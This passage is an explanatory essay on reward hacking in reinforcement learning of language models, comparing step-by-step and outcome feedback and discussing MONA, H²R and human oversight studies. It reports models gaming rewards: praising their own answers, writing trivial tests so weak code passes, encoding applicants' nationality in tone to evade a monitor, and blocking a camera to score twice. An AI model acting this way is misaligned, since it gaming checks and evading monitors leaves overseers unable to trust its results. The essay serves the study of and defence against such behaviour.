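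Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more directly by adding known biases to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as certain words or praise for its own answer. In six of eight runs, the model found and exploited the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

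In one run on instruction following, the model learned to praise its own answers. Its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7% before training to 23.7%, while a model trained without the planted bias scored 33.3%. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5% and the model trained without the bias scored 8.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

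An outside test can also have the same gaps as the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their results with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It confirmed that the model trained with the weak judge got worse after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. But about 76% of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward adding content, so it is a poor test of whether responses have become bloated or less accurate.

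For the market report, a program could at least confirm that every source exists and contains the quoted figures. A developer could also set aside some past decisions with known results as tests, and let the agent search only documents from before each decision. Such cases would be few, and the model's original training data may include the outcomes. But they would test the recommendation itself, which none of the judges can do.

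## Whether step-by-step feedback is safer than outcome feedback

When an agent writes a report on whether to enter a market, a judge's opinion is the only available score. The developer can have the judge score the agent's steps, such as its choice of competitors to study, or only the finished recommendation. Researchers disagree about which is safer. The disagreement is partly about what the judge should look at and partly about whether a good score late in an attempt should also reinforce earlier steps.

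### The case for each side

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought argues for judging a system's steps. It calls a system process-based if people understand how its task breaks into parts and supervise the reasoning in each part, and outcome-based if training optimises the whole system for its final results. For a system that advises businesses, outcome-based training would reward decisions that later made money, while process-based training would have the system imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor before the results are known.

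Ought saw two benefits in process-based training. It can be used where results arrive too late or never, as in long-range forecasting. It also gives an agent no reason to tamper with how people measure results, because the agent is not rewarded for them. Outcome rewards favour whatever scores well, including methods that nobody would have approved.

Early experiments gave some support to the view that step-by-step feedback is safer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of correct answers on school mathematics problems, but that feedback on steps led to fewer errors in the reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that a scorer trained on step labels was better at picking out correct solutions to harder problems than one trained on final answers. Their scorer chose among finished solutions, so the experiment didn't test what happens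 when a model is trained to get high scores from it.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 explains why the company didn't use learned step scores in training. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, automatic labels for them are unreliable, and human labels are expensive. A learned scorer can also lead to reward hacking, and it needs retraining, which complicates the training process. *VeriGate* (2026) also describes learned step scorers as open to bias and exploitation. It describes outcome rewards as hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy.

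Step feedback can also rule out good methods that the supervisor doesn't recognise. Ought conceded that training a whole system for one metric could almost always improve its score on that metric, and that this approach had already displaced more structured systems in image and language processing.

The mathematics models that learned to get high scores from a step judge by writing "Thank you" support the worry that extra targets can be exploited. But many step-score methods also let rewards from later steps reinforce earlier ones, which is a separate problem.

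### Training each step only for its own score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove that second source. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, it favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

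Here r_I is the reward the action earns immediately, and r_A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action without seeing its results. The training is myopic because later rewards don't affect how the action is reinforced. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands how each step helps.

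One of the experiments shows the difference. An agent reads a programming problem, writes tests for it, and then writes code that has to pass those tests. A language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether they cover the problem, so the agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. In the experiment, the score for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose trivial tests score 0.9 and thorough ones 1, and the agent's code passes every trivial test but only 60% of the thorough ones.

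| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only 0.09 with 0.10, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. When it trains the second step, it treats the tests as fixed and rewards code that passes more of them.

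Adding up subgoal rewards over an attempt therefore isn't the same as MONA, even if every reward is identical. A potential function wouldn't help, because it leaves the best policy for the total reward unchanged, and in this example that policy is to cheat. Ordinary group-relative training has the same problem because it gives every step of a rollout the same credit, so passing the tests reinforces having made them easy. To apply MONA, a developer would have to compare alternative steps from the same state.

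### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran the coding experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, training ten agents with each method on the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that wrote tests that all had the same correct output, followed by code that did little more than return that output. These agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on thorough held-out tests. The researchers had first prompted the model to program badly, to leave room for improvement, so it is hard to predict the size of the gain for a normal model.

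In the second experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to get past the monitor by changing their tone. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, one agent wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that the margin needed careful consideration when the same applicant was English. These agents scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA agents scored about as high as the honest information allowed, and swapping the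 nationalities did not change their scores.

In the third experiment, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. The attempt ended when a camera detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the data released with the original experiment, that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way in 91.5% of attempts. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

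All three tasks were built to make this kind of cheating possible and easy to detect, and the two with language models had only two steps. The results are good evidence that passing rewards back causes the cheating, because nothing else differed between the two methods. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that takes sixty steps to write a market report.

The coding result may partly reflect the preferences of the judge that scored the tests. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) pointed out to David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, that if trivial and thorough tests had scored equally, MONA would have had no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the judge probably favored thorough tests slightly, despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't tested a judge without that preference. But he noted that the same judge scored both kinds of agent. Both points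 seem right. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a cheat, but what the agent does instead depends on the overseer's preferences and on how the model behaved before training.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote a separate rule to print the expected answer for each test, and the researchers had to discourage this by penalising long code. They argue that cheats confined to one step are easier to notice. A developer should therefore make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

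### Approval has to come before the result

Step-by-step feedback can have the same problem as outcome feedback if approval depends on what happens next. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision when given it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because this led the fixed copy to decide correctly. For the same reason, MONA rules out step scores calculated from which attempts eventually succeeded.

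Making overseers better informed can bring the problem back in a less obvious way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on how well each loan decision will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The cheat would then earn approval through the market price, although nobody relying on that price would know why.

Even approval given in advance can go wrong if the overseer misjudges where an action will lead. Filan describes an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about a model writing a book. An overseer might approve the first paragraph because they picture a book that sells well, without realising that it would be propaganda. An agent trained on this approval is still working towards a bad result, guided by the overseer's foresight instead of its own.

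### What the restriction costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the true value of each step under optimal play. If approval instead reflects how well a human expert would finish from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step at every point and the expert may not. Both results measure success by the original reward and assume perfect training.

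No real overseer knows the true value of each step. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have scored it low. The MONA paper accepts the loss of such moves because a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the reward. For the systems of early 2025, it recommended closer monitoring instead of MONA.

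*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), which discusses essentially the same idea, argues that step-by-step feedback could limit a very capable agent so much that it would achieve nothing significant. An agent that has worked on a project for weeks knows things that its overseer doesn't. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature was used to temper the steel. This may be the right question, but the overseer may have to redo much of the project to distinguish it from thousands of similar proposals that would achieve nothing.

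Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge because their value depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard may be unsure of the rules, or it may have learned that claiming to be unsure earns approval.

This objection is strongest for long projects, which the MONA experiments didn't include. It also assumes a different kind of AI from today's language models, as the essay acknowledges. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from text, so it may need less training on outcomes to be useful. Its notes can also give the overseer some of the missing context, but the agent can learn to write them persuasively.

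In the camera task, Heath replaced perfect approval with less reliable approval from simple models trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this result can't show whether learned approval is safe or how much it would reduce performance after full training.

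### Splitting the work to judge the result

A developer can also use subgoals to help people judge finished work, without rewarding the agent for reaching them. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise whole books this way. The model summarised short passages, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one remained. A person could check each summary against the short text it came from instead of reading the whole book.

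This helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts will still disagree about some parts of a difficult research question. It also warns that treating related findings as independent makes the combined conclusion look more certain than it is. For example, five sections of a market report that all rely on the same sales forecast don't provide five separate reasons to trust the report's conclusion.

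In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 3,957 questions like those that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or a factual claim is true. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to a person. The final answer was the most common one among three people.

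Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself. People therefore corrected Gemini's errors on about 8% of all questions, down from 13%. An overseer is most useful when the model is wrong, so the result is worse for safety even though average accuracy rose.

Splitting the questions may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Another group saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons for each but no smaller questions, and their accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell by a similar amount, from 36.7% to 20.6%. In both conditions, people saw a model's answers before giving their own. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons don't prove that the help caused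 the changes, but they are still a reason not to let the model that did the work also fill in the checklist for judging it.

How finely to split the work depends on how reliable the judge is. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce AI research, typically splits its grading criteria for one paper into hundreds of parts. Grading took experts tens of hours. It notes that a more reliable judge can work with fewer parts.

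People can also judge critiques of the work instead of judging the work's parts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56% of the time. Exam questions have known answers, but a convincing critique of market advice may be wrong too.

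### Keeping the final judgement separate

Developers can keep some of the benefits of subgoals without letting step scores replace the final judgement. The simplest way is to use subgoals only to make training data. An agent could practise comparing competitors' prices as a separate task, then write full reports that a judge scores only at the end. The practice tasks still need reliable checks, but the agent has no step scores to exploit while writing a full report. It can still exploit the final judge, however, and nothing restricts it to methods that people understand. If the developer also uses high-scoring reports as demonstrations, the agent will imitate any tricks that earned those scores.

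Another arrangement gives credit for steps only when the final work is accepted. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, used this rule to train models on three-part mathematics problems. A wrong answer earned 0. A correct one earned

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, q/4),

where q is a judge's score from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.7% accuracy with this rule and 39.1% when wrong answers could also earn credit for their reasoning. That difference is only three of the 46 test problems. The stronger evidence is that, without the rule, 34% of wrong solutions received a reasoning score of 3 or more.

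*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, also reports that rewarding good behaviour only when the answer was right stopped reward hacking. It adds that this rule does not help an agent that almost never succeeds, because every reward is close to zero.

The rule can also steer an agent away from a good but unfamiliar method. Suppose an accepted attempt earns between a and 1, depending on its steps, and a rejected one earns 0. If the best possible success rate is p*, the policy that reaches it earns at least a·p*. A policy with success rate p earns at most p, so training can prefer it only if

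p ≥ a·p*.

In the method of Tu and colleagues, a correct answer earns at least 0.7, so the agent could give up at most 30% of its successes for better-looking reasoning. Other versions let it give up many more. *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.25 for a correct answer and up to about 0.86 more for steps that match a reference solution and agree with the final answer. If we ignore a small reward for format, an unfamiliar method that always works could earn 0.25, while one that follows the reference and works only a quarter of the time could earn about 0.28 on average.

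When work can't be verified, "accepted" also means accepted by a judge, so an agent that fools the final judge earns the step credit as well. Tu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a proof was correct, but it could compare the proof with a human-written solution, while a judge of market advice has no such reference.

A developer can also keep one evaluator out of training. The agents that wrote trivial tests earned higher training rewards than the MONA agents on every attempt, and only the held-out tests showed that they were worse programmers. Developers can add such an evaluator to any form of training, including MONA.

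A separate evaluation can reveal a problem but doesn't prevent one, and if the developer keeps using it to choose between models, the selection can favor models that fool it. If 20 bad models each have an independent 5% chance of fooling it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The evaluation can also have the same preferences as the training judge. Human experts avoid some of those shared errors, but results from Shi and colleagues suggest that they may miss more mistakes after seeing a model's answer. For the market report, experts could study the evidence and write their own recommendation before they read the agent's.
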